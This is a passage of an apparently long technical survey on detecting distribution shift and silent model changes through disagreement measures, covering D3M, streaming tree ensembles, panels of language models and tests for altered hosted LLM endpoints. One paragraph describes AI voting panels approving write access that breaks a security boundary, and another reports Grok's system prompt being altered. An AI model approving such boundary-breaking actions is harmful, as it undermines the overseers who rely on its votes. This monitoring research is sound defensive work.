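KL was best at detecting changed inputs on CIFAR-100, although it had been worst at estimating error. Schirmer and colleagues suggest that it picks up information about the change that does not help to estimate error. This could happen if, for example, two members both recognise a cat in a foggy photograph, one with probability 0.999 and the other with 0.9. Both are right, so their top-1 error is zero, but the average of the two KL divergences is 0.233 nats. If clean photographs normally score near zero, this score is good evidence of fog, but it is poor evidence that either member is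 wrong.

The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. A corrupted photograph counts the same whether it scores 1 nat or 9, provided both values are above the scores of the clean photographs. In an average, a score of 9 counts nine times as much as a score of 1. Estimating error requires averaging the scores, so a few photographs on which the members assign very small probabilities can dominate the estimate from KL. The JSD and Hellinger distance limit this effect because they are bounded, and top-1 disagreement gives every photograph a score of 0 or 1.

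The gain from running a second model is small. On severely corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, KL between the two models beats a single model's confidence by 2.6 points and its largest logit by about 2. On CIFAR-10, KL beats confidence by less than half a point. The choice among the three full-distribution measures matters even less, and top-1 disagreement does worse than a single model's confidence in every column.

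KL's small advantage over single-model confidence may disappear when an alarm averages scores over many inputs. If the scores had normal distributions with equal spread, averaging over 100 mildly corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs would raise the AUC from 61.8 to 99.9 for KL, and from 60.7 to 99.7 for single-model confidence. Real scores are not normal, but the general effect of larger samples is well established. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that two monitoring programs for satellite images detected changes more often as the number of images per test increased. However, the operator must wait longer to collect the images for each test.

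### From disagreement to an alarm

An operator can use a rise in disagreement as an alarm once they know how much disagreement is normal. Detectron, published in 2023, trains a second model, the critic, to disagree with the deployed classifier as much as possible on new inputs. If the critic can disagree more often than it could on ordinary inputs, Detectron flags a harmful change. The drawback is that the operator must keep the training data and train a new critic for each test.

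Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid this retraining with D3M, a three-stage method described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

1. **Training.** The final layer of the classifier learns a probability distribution over logits for each input, in place of one fixed set of logits. The deployed model's answer is the top class after averaging over that distribution.
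2. **Calibration.** D3M draws a batch of ordinary inputs that the model did not train on. For each input it samples 5,000 sets of logits, converts each set to probabilities and picks a class at random according to them. This produces 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch. D3M finds the share of inputs on which each set differs from the deployed model's answers and keeps the largest share. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, and the 90th percentile of the results becomes the threshold for a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.
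3. **Deployment.** D3M collects an unlabelled batch of the same size, computes the largest share in the same way and raises an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

D3M's statistic is a form of top-1 disagreement, not a KL divergence or a JSD. D3M uses KL only in training, to keep the distribution over logits close to a standard one. The statistic differs from ordinary top-1 disagreement because each alternative answer is a random draw, not a member's first choice. If an input's logits hardly varied between draws and the model gave its top class a probability of 0.6, about 40% of the draws would disagree. The statistic therefore reflects a model's own uncertainty, which the JSD subtracts. In this respect, it partly resembles the single-model confidence score.

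Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The classifier used 900 features, including laboratory results and diagnoses, to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained one model on data from before 2018 and then ran it on patients from each half-year up to the end of 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, so any alarm would have been false, and D3M kept its false-alarm rate low at a nominal level of 5%.

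Another model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and received batches with a growing share of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8% compared with 0.8% in the younger group. Its performance fell sharply, and D3M and all the competing methods detected the change. Nguyen and colleagues show the hospital detection rates in charts. They give exact rates for three public data sets, at a nominal false-alarm level of 10%:

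| Changed inputs | D3M, 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% | 83% |
| Camelyon17, slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

With 200 inputs, D3M almost never missed a change. With 50 or fewer, its results on the heart patients varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 to 33 percentage points. A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones did better there, detecting the change in 98% of tests with 50 patients, but it responds to any change in the inputs, including harmless ones.

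The published detection rates are probably higher than an operator would get. Nguyen and colleagues averaged only over training runs whose false-alarm rate on ordinary data was below 10%, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. An operator could do the same, since this requires only ordinary data. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the changes being tested, and an operator has no examples of future drift. Jung and Lau use a stricter procedure in their CIFAR-10 tests of Jensen-Shannon disagreement, keeping the unfamiliar objects and corruptions out of both the training and the choice of threshold.

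Nguyen and colleagues also prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, assuming that the correct answer to each input stays the same. Its false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level. Detection fails if other models that fit the training data can disagree with the deployed model as much on ordinary inputs as on new ones, which is more likely when the deployed model is poor. The method then detects harmful changes about as rarely as it raises false alarms.

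The proof that an alarm from D3M means lower accuracy requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation between the old and new inputs. Total variation is the largest possible change in the probability of any set of inputs, so the disagreement rate cannot rise by more than that. The condition therefore never holds when the inputs have changed, and only the experiments support treating D3M's alarms as signs of lower accuracy.

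### Streaming tree ensembles

Many systems that process transactions or sensor readings use ensembles of incremental decision trees, which learn from each record as it arrives. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement can be used to detect changes in the data these ensembles receive. They split each batch of records into an earlier and a later part and trained a copy of the ensemble on each, using the reverse of the ensemble's own predictions as labels, so that "yes" became "no". They then measured how often each pair of members disagreed and raised an alarm if the results for the two copies differed significantly. This method also compares final answers rather than calculating a divergence.

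The ensembles had 100 members, either trees or small neural networks. The data were artificial streams of 90,000 records with known changes. The table shows the average number of records before detection for abrupt changes, with the number of false alarms in brackets. The last column shows results for HDDM-A, a detector that monitors the error rate and therefore needs the correct answers.

| Stream | Networks, disagreement | Trees, disagreement | HDDM-A, with labels |
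|---|---|---|---|
| RBF2 | 910 (4) | 2,840 (12) | 1,781 (8) |
| SEA0 | 365 (1) | 2,025 (0) | 71 (0) |
| SEA1 | 980 (0) | 1,775 (6) | 257 (3) |
| SEA2 | 1,620 (1) | 2,275 (5) | 499 (6) |
| Hyp0 | 685 (1) | 1,400 (17) | 33 (2) |
| Hyp1 | 490 (0) | 2,000 (18) | 61 (2) |

Disagreement among trees detected abrupt changes later than HDDM-A on all six streams, and later than disagreement among networks. The networks also detected abrupt changes later than HDDM-A on five of the six streams, because they worked without labels. For gradual changes, the trees were faster than HDDM-A on three of six streams, but they raised more false alarms on every one.

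Sá Neves and colleagues attribute the trees' poor results to rigidity. A neural network can adjust all its weights in response to a new batch. An incremental tree learns mainly by adding branches and rarely revises existing ones. It adds a branch only when there is enough evidence that the new split is better than the alternatives. Training on reversed labels may therefore barely change the trees, which makes their disagreement a poor indicator of whether the new data conflict with the old. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out other differences between trees and networks as the cause.

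The streaming results do not rule out trees in general. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) uses Detectron with XGBoost as the critic for the heart-disease data. XGBoost builds trees from a whole batch at once, so they can fit the new batch from the start. Still, the streaming results and Baek and colleagues' finding that only neural networks have matching agreement and accuracy lines are together a reason to test a disagreement alarm on the type of model it will monitor.

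### Drift that moves every member alike

Disagreement cannot reveal a change in the correct answers if the inputs look the same. Suppose fraudsters start making purchases that resemble those of honest customers. Members with fixed weights give the same outputs to the same kinds of purchases as before, so the distributions of JSD, KL and top-1 disagreement don't change while the error rate rises.

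Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, demonstrated this kind of failure with about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection data set and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before the correct labels arrived. A combination of indicators that need no labels detected drift in every monitoring window when the inputs had changed, but did not detect drift that changed only the relation between transactions and fraud. Solozobov lists seven types of indicator, including disagreement between models, and implemented three of them. No combination of the seven that uses only the inputs and the models' outputs could have detected the second kind of drift.

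Information theory shows what is missing. Let Z record whether an example comes from the old or the new data, X its input and Y its correct label. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) uses the identity

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X),

where I is mutual information. The first term on the right measures the change in the inputs. If old and new examples are equally common, it is the JSD between the old and new input distributions. The second measures the change in the correct label for a given input. A JSD between members depends only on X, so it can carry no more information about Z than the first term. To estimate the second term, the paper trains one classifier to guess Z from the input alone and another to guess it from the input and the label, then subtracts the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. This cannot be done without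 labels.

A change in the inputs can also mislead all the members in the same way. Suppose the new laboratory's stain makes malignant tissue look pale, and all five networks learned from the original slides that pale tissue is benign. On a malignant slide, each member's probability for "malignant" might fall from 0.95 to 0.05, but the JSD would stay at zero because all five still agree. Networks trained on the same slides are especially likely to share such a shortcut. Networks trained on different data may not share it, although even language models from different companies can share errors.

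Average disagreement can also rise even if no member has become worse at recognising any class. Suppose the members have a JSD of 0.01 bits on common blood cells and 0.10 bits on a rare type. If the rare type increases from 5% to 20% of the samples, the average JSD nearly doubles, from 0.0145 to 0.028 bits. Reporting the JSD separately for each predicted class would show the cause, provided most predictions are still correct.

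A small sample of labelled inputs can reveal some of the errors that disagreement misses. With 300 labels, an alarm set at 22 or more errors would detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% about 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%, even if every member made the same mistakes. But the labels may arrive late. In the hospital study, the outcome is known 14 days after the prediction, so an alarm based on disagreement can come at most about two weeks before one based on actual deaths. The delay can be days or weeks for card fraud and years for some clinical predictions.

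## Panels of different language models

Language models from different developers disagree even when nothing is wrong, because they differ in size, training data and instructions. A panel of such models therefore normally has a divergence well above zero, and an operator has to compare each new score with the panel's usual level. The models also phrase the same answer differently, so the operator first has to separate differences in meaning from differences in wording.

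### From free text to a divergence

Suppose an operator asks three models, X, Y and Z, which city housed Australia's parliament in 1920. The correct answer is Melbourne, but Canberra, where parliament moved in 1927, is a tempting mistake. The operator draws ten answers from each model, at a temperature high enough for them to vary. A program then groups all thirty answers together by meaning, so the three models share one list of groups. The table shows the share of each model's answers in each group.

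| | Melbourne | Canberra | Sydney | Entropy (bits) | Member term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.268 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.157 | 0.133 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.922 | 0.617 |
| Mean distribution | 0.533 | 0.4 | 0.067 | 1.273 | |

The JSD is 0.339 bits. With so few answers, the chi-square approximation gives about 0.1 bits even for three identical models. Z therefore probably differs from the others, but the estimate is rough.

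Grouping errors can change the result much more than sampling does. A common rule puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. "Parliament House in Melbourne" implies "Melbourne", but "Melbourne" does not imply "Parliament House in Melbourne". If Y always names the building, its seven correct answers form a separate group, and the JSD rises to 0.867 bits although X and Y agree. Each model's answers still form groups of the same sizes, so the models' entropies stay the same and the error affects only the JSD. An update that only made one model's answers more detailed could therefore set off a false alarm.

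A rule that is too loose hides disagreement instead. If the program merged Melbourne and Canberra because both have been Australia's seat of government, the JSD would fall to 0.041 bits and would no longer reflect Z's mistake. Sun and colleagues suggest extracting the short answer from each response before grouping, which would help with the extra detail but not if the program misjudges whether two answers mean the same thing.

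The number of groups also affects scaled scores. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) divides the JSD by the logarithm of the number of models or the number of groups, whichever is smaller, which gives 0.214 in the example. The two stray "Sydney" answers raise the JSD slightly but lower the scaled score, because they add a third group. If they had been "Canberra", the JSD would have been 0.306 bits and the scaled score also 0.306.

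### Disagreement compared with a single model's uncertainty

To justify the extra compute, a panel's disagreement should reveal errors that a single model's uncertainty would miss. The usual measure of that uncertainty is semantic entropy, the entropy of one model's distribution over groups of answers. Three studies from 2026 report both panel disagreement and single-model uncertainty.

Sun and colleagues used 200 trivia questions and panels of two or three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues tested a system in which three small models that can read images gathered evidence over three rounds. A text-only model then used the evidence to answer 100 science questions. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens at which two models disagreed strongly about the next step of a mathematical solution. The table gives the AUC for separating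 wrong answers from right ones.

| Test | Disagreement | Single-model uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, two models | 0.661 | 0.670 | −0.009 |
| Sun and colleagues, three models | 0.716 | 0.687 | +0.029 |
| Yu and colleagues, average over three rounds | 0.603 | 0.601 | +0.002 |
| Li and colleagues, count of divergent tokens | 0.753 | 0.738 | +0.015 |

In the first three rows, the single-model score is the average semantic entropy of the panel's members. In the last row, it is the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to its own solution.

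None of these differences is large, and some are too small to interpret. Yu and colleagues' system got 37 of its 100 answers wrong, which implies a standard error of about 0.06 for each AUC. Sun and colleagues note that average semantic entropy should equal one component of their score when all models have equal weight, but with three models they report 0.687 and 0.673 for the two. That gap is half the margin by which disagreement outperforms entropy.

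Sun and colleagues also measured how accuracy improves as the system withholds its most uncertain answers. With three models, disagreement did slightly worse on this measure than semantic entropy (0.116 against 0.123). The third model was much weaker than the other two, and adding it cut the accuracy of the panel's answers from 57.5% to 37.5%, so the two-model and three-model results concern different sets of errors.

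The best-performing measure in Sun and colleagues' test was Collaborative Entropy, the sum of average semantic entropy and disagreement. It scored 0.683 with two models and 0.772 with three. With equal weights, this sum is the entropy of the panel's mean distribution, so it measures total uncertainty, not just disagreement. On another set of questions, its score fell from 0.878 to 0.811 when the panel contained two copies of each model instead of one. Duplicating every model changes neither the mean distribution nor the average entropy, so the fall may reflect little more than sampling variation.

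Yu and colleagues found a similar advantage for total uncertainty, the entropy of the mean distribution, in a larger test. They took eight small open models, six large open ones and six commercial ones, and formed every possible panel of three within each group. Each model answered each of 600 questions about images ten times. Total uncertainty had the highest AUC for small models (0.764) and large open models (0.906). The JSD was best only for commercial models, at 0.819 against 0.793 for total uncertainty. That comparison uses twenty panels built from the same six models, so each model appears in half of them.

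As Yu and colleagues increased the number of small models in the panel from two to eight, the AUC of total uncertainty rose from 0.757 to 0.840, while that of the JSD fell from 0.709 to 0.588. They explain that the JSD measures conflict between models rather than error in the combined answer. In a panel of eight, two dissenting models can raise the JSD without changing which answer wins.

The JSD still did better than relying on whichever model had the lowest entropy, which scored 0.660 for pairs and 0.519 for panels of eight. The comparison is not quite like-for-like, because each method had to detect errors in its own chosen answers. Yu and colleagues also report that the JSD identified conflict between models with an AUC of up to 0.982. They define conflict as a difference between the models' most common answers and compute it from the same samples as the JSD, so a high score was almost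 guaranteed.

According to Yu and colleagues, MUSE, a method from Kruse and colleagues (2025), uses the JSD to select a well-calibrated subset of language models and combine their answers. A change in the divergence could therefore alter the panel's membership instead of raising an alarm.

These studies give little guidance on which divergence to use for detecting errors. Sun and colleagues compared KL with other divergences, but they measured accuracy gains rather than success at finding errors. Their comparison included Hellinger distance, with a gain of 23.0%, and Wasserstein distance, with 20.5%. The gains are hard to interpret because the paper reports the accuracy of the same two-model panel as 65 to 70% in one analysis and 92 to 95% in another.

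### Counting disagreements along one solution

Li and colleagues' method estimates confidence from a single answer, without sampling many answers and grouping them. One model writes a solution to a mathematics problem. A smaller model from the same family reads that solution, and the method computes the JSD between the two models' next-token distributions at each position. A token counts as divergent if the JSD, which can be at most 1 bit, exceeds a threshold that ranges from 0.50 to 0.85 depending on the model family. Confidence starts at 95% and falls by 9 percentage points for each divergent token, down to 5% at ten or more.

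Li and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of problems. The average AUCs across the models show that the count worked well only on the easier sets:

| Problems | Average accuracy | Model's own probability | Divergent-token count | Count and probability combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83% | 0.685 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
| AMC 2023 | 67% | 0.709 | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| AIME 2024 | 22% | 0.748 | 0.691 | 0.784 |
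| AIME 2025 | 19% | 0.809 | 0.718 | 0.833 |

On the two hardest sets, the count did worse than the model's own probability. One possible reason is the cap at ten, since a long solution to a hard problem may exceed it whether or not the final answer is right. Another is that the thresholds came from problems similar to those in MATH-500, where the count did best. Combining the count with the model's average token probability did better than the model's own probability on all four sets, so the disagreement added information.

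Li and colleagues emphasize calibration error more, which is the average gap between a confidence score and the actual share of correct answers. It was 13.0% for the count and 32.7 to 42.4% for the standard single-model scores. However, they computed it on samples balanced between right and wrong answers, where a constant confidence of 50% would have zero calibration error but be useless for finding mistakes. Most of the improvement may therefore come from lowering overconfident scores towards 50%.

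Long solutions contain more divergent tokens and are more often wrong, so the count of divergent tokens might only reflect length. To check this, Li and colleagues divided the count by the number of tokens in each solution. For one model on MATH-500, accuracy still fell from 97–99% in the tenth of solutions with the lowest ratio to 45–54% in the tenth with the highest. They found a similar pattern when they replaced the JSD with KL divergence in each direction, but the best threshold for KL varied more from model to model, which makes it harder to set in advance.

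When a hosted model's probabilities are unavailable, two other models read its solution instead. The divergence between them does not directly measure the hosted model's own distribution. On DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to four sets of contest problems, the count had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.84 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. However, asking for that confidence lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 57.5% to 51.5%.

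### When the models make the same mistake

The main objection to relying on agreement between language models is that models trained on similar data can share misconceptions, much as classifiers trained on the same slides can learn the same shortcut.

When the models in a panel share errors, they can disagree less while their agreement becomes much less reliable. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52% of questions, and 1.5% of those unanimous answers are wrong. If instead half of each model's errors come from a misconception that all three share, and the rest are independent, they agree on 73% of questions, and 13.8% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

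Research on real models suggests that their errors often overlap. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies of large groups of models, one by Kim and colleagues and one by Goel and colleagues. Both found that errors are more correlated among accurate models than among weaker ones, across designs and providers. If this pattern continues, replacing every model in a panel with a better one could reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by disagreement.

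He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, discuss the consequences for systems in which several AI models vote on whether to carry out an action. In their example, every model follows the voting rules, but the models approve a request to give a software account write access to a live system, even though this breaks a security boundary. He and Yu argue that safety depends on how many votes a single wrong decision can attract, and that one cannot determine this by counting providers or model names. Their paper is theoretical, but it cites evidence that polling language models can amplify shared misconceptions, and an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together.

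In defence of panels, some of the overlap in errors may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from the models. Suppose two models err independently on any given question, and each is wrong on 5% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong on 20% overall. Both are wrong on 6.25%, compared with the 4% expected from their overall error rates, even though they share no misconceptions.

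Comparing errors on questions of similar difficulty removes this effect. Checking whether the models choose the same wrong answer also helps. If two models both answer a four-option question incorrectly, and each picks independently and evenly among the three wrong options, they will agree a third of the time. A higher rate suggests a shared cause, but that cause may be the question itself, if one wrong option is especially tempting.

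The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A model trained on different data may expose a misconception that comes from shared training, but a misleading question may cause it to make the same error as the others.

### Sixteen models and fewer than two effective formulations

Vega-Barbas and colleagues studied overlap in a task with no single correct answer. They asked sixteen language models from ten families to write an interpretation, or formulation, of each of fifteen fictional psychotherapy cases. The models had to choose one or more therapeutic frameworks from a list of ten and write 600 to 800 words in Spanish. Each model ran thirty times on each case, which produced 7,082 usable formulations in total.

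The study measured variety with the Vendi Score rather than the JSD. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and a program computes the cosine similarity of every pair. The program then finds the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, divides them by their sum so that they can be treated as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their entropy. For sixteen texts, the score ranges from 1, when all are identical, to 16, when every pair has a similarity of zero.

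The sixteen models scored 1.69 on average. Sixteen formulations by a single model scored 1.43, so using many models added the equivalent of about a quarter of a formulation. This probably understates their contribution, because the single-model baseline includes some extra variation. The single model received the list of frameworks in different orders across its sixteen texts, while the panel received the same order in each run. Vega-Barbas and colleagues added the baseline after seeing the main results and treat it as an upper limit on one model's variety.

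The Vendi Score of 1.69 does not mean that the panel offered fewer than two clinical opinions. Sixteen texts would score only 1.76 if every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.9, and texts about the same patient in the same format may be that similar even when they disagree. In a typical run, about 31% of the models chose a framework other than the most common one. Yet the score was only slightly higher in the quarter of runs with the least agreement on a framework (1.70) than in the quarter with the most (1.64). A JSD over the chosen frameworks would measure only that choice and could give a very different result for the same panel.

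The cause of the similarity is also uncertain. The models may share habits from their training, or the cases may allow fewer reasonable interpretations than their author intended. Seven cases written to allow several interpretations scored slightly lower than the others, but nobody had independently checked that they allowed more interpretations. Vega-Barbas and colleagues say that separating the two explanations would require varying the cases while keeping the panel fixed.

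### Why the outlier depends on the panel

An operator who sees high divergence will usually want to know which model is responsible. In the example about Australia's parliament, Z has by far the largest member term. Suppose the operator now adds two more models, both of which happen to answer exactly as Z does. The mean distribution shifts towards Canberra, and the member terms change with it:

| | Member term with three models (bits) | Member term with five models (bits) |
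|---|---|---|
| X | 0.268 | 0.625 |
| Y | 0.133 | 0.407 |
| Z | 0.617 | 0.259 |

X is now the outlier, although its answers have not changed and it is the most accurate model in the panel. The combined answer has also switched from Melbourne to Canberra. Adding models that share a mistake can therefore make a correct model look faulty.

Vega-Barbas and colleagues observed a similar change in practice. In an earlier test of three models on the same cases, GPT-4o was the most divergent model in 67% of runs and the most frequent outlier in 13 of the 15 cases. Among sixteen models, it was the most divergent in 20% of runs and the most frequent outlier in only two cases. Two models absent from the smaller panel, Ministral 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, were the outlier more often. The study measured each model's distance from the others by average cosine similarity, but this depends on the panel in the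 same way as a member term in the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

However, the outlier is not a random member of the panel. In the larger panel, the identity of the model accounted for 47% of the variation in distance from the others, and the case accounted for 20%. Four models were never the outlier in the 450 runs. Size did not reliably predict which models would stand out. Among four pairs of larger and smaller models from the same family, the smaller model was further from the rest in two pairs and the larger model in the other two.

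This consistency lets an operator compare each model's member term with its own past values, as long as the rest of the panel stays the same. If the operator replaces a member, or a provider updates one without notice, every other model's term can change too. After a planned replacement, the operator should run the new panel on the same fixed set of prompts and record a new baseline before treating any rise as a warning.

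## Hosted models that change without notice

A hosted language model can change while its name and address stay the same. To check for this, an operator can compare the model at two different times, or compare models served under the same name by two providers.

### What can change

A provider can train the model further, install a newer version or serve a different model under the old name. It can also quantise the same model, storing the weights with fewer bits to save money, which alters the model's probabilities. It can rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede the user's text. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also lists changes to the tokeniser, sampling settings, caching, serving software and hardware. Ordinary health checks miss all of these changes because they measure only whether an endpoint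 responds and how fast.

Publishing the weights does not solve the problem, because few users can run the largest models themselves. The official guide for Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, specifies at least 16 GPUs for one common configuration, as Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Ventor-QTest*. Most users therefore rent such models from a provider and have to trust that it is running the model it names.

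*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. In statements the paper cites, xAI and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. By that account, two were compromises and one was drift. Monitoring xAI's developer API might not have caught any of the three, because the altered prompts were in the version of Grok that runs on X.

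In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made its Claude models' answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), citing Anthropic's postmortem, reports that the faults went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Even a fault of that size can produce a low divergence. Suppose 16% of requests are randomly routed to faulty servers, which give only answers that healthy servers never give. The off-support mass is then 0.16, and the JSD between the endpoint's answers before and during the fault is 0.085 bits. If the faulty servers corrupt only one in ten of their answers, the JSD falls to 0.008 bits.

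### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel, a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. Their kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The MMD is

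(similarity of two reference answers) + (similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (similarity of one answer from each),

with each similarity averaged over many pairs. Suppose two answers from the same member match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different members match at only 15. Before scaling, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. For identical members it would be close to zero.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions of five models with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that makes a provider's text recognisable.) The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could detect fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, so a change can affect answers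 to prompts on unrelated subjects.

They then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was, with an MMD of 0.03 in both cases.

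Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that alter the output distribution. One of them, Together AI, had disclosed quantisation, but its endpoints passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper states that no provider received the results before publication.

Model Equality Testing is less reliable when the reference and the endpoint have different settings. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with themselves under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents, and the test raised false alarms in 29 of the 30 trials. A new system prompt does change the output distribution, which the test is supposed to detect, so these are false alarms only if the operator wants to know whether the provider has substituted another model.

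Fang and colleagues designed a method for that narrower purpose. They ask the reference model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions that it answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong. The score is the share of the endpoint's answers that do not match, which is close to top-1 disagreement. In the same tests, this method raised no false alarms and detected all 60 substitutions. Fang and colleagues also tested resellers of commercial models and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. One reseller's version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from the reference answers on 43.8% of the questions, compared with 1.3% for the reference model when asked again.

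This tolerance has a cost. A method that ignores system prompts as far as possible would probably miss an incident like Grok's.

### Tracking the logprobs of one token

Log Probability Tracking (LT), which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues published in December 2025, compares two periods and needs only one output token per request.

1. Send the letter "x" as the prompt, and ask for one output token and the highest logprobs the endpoint will return.
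2. Repeat the request to collect the same number of responses in each period.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a response lacks one of these tokens, fill the gap with the smallest logprob in that response.
4. Average each token's logprob over the responses in each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
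6. Run a permutation test on S.

Averaging smooths out the small variations that server load causes.

S gives every listed token equal weight, whereas KL and the JSD give more weight to probable tokens. Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities (0.989, 0.01, 0.001), and an update changes them to (0.9899, 0.01, 0.0001). S is 0.77 nats, almost entirely because of the rarest token. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is 0.0014 nats. The JSD is 0.0002 nats, about the size of the batch-size effect in Wu and Xu's tests of identical models. This helps explain why LT is so sensitive. It also means an alarm may concern a token that users would see at most once in a thousand answers.

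Chauvin and colleagues tested LT on 290 versions of five small open models, which they had altered by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. LT detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand with an AUC above 0.9, while Model Equality Testing reached that level only when half the weights were removed. Another competing method checked the accuracy of answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The table shows the results for all 290 versions, with the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

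| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for LT and the algebra questions overlap, so LT's clearest advantage over them is its cost. Judging by the number of tokens in each test, $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour. Each test in the benchmark used ten responses from each member, so collecting the new responses at that rate would take ten hours. Collecting all ten every hour would cost about $1.42 a year.

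### Changes on real endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also used LT to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. This rule is much stricter than a permutation test, so the AUC of 0.915 does not describe its accuracy.

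They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, but it was 2.2 for the provider Fireworks and zero for OpenAI's 19 endpoints. In one case, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser.

No provider confirmed a specific change. Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, it is unknown how many of LT's alarms were false or how many changes it missed.

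LT also needs logprobs, but only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Access can also disappear. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface.

### Inputs where two tokens nearly tie

B3IT, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues published in February 2026, works without logprobs. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output, and sets the temperature to zero or as close as the endpoint allows.

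To see why this helps, suppose the logits of two tokens differ by d. At temperature T, the more likely token has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

If an update raises d from 0 to 0.01, p rises from 0.5 to 0.5025 at a temperature of 1. Detecting that change would take hundreds of thousands of answers. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update raises p to 0.99995, so a handful of answers is enough.

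The Fisher information, which measures how much one answer reveals about d, is p(1 − p)/T². With an exact tie this is 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature falls to zero. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the information falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of tied tokens. At zero temperature, a border input is therefore extremely sensitive to small changes, while an ordinary prompt is almost useless for detecting them.

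Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and varying server load make the same prompt produce different tokens often enough to be useful. B3IT finds border inputs by sending many single-token prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. In a survey of 131 endpoints, sending 2,000 prompts to each endpoint revealed at least one border input on 76% of them.

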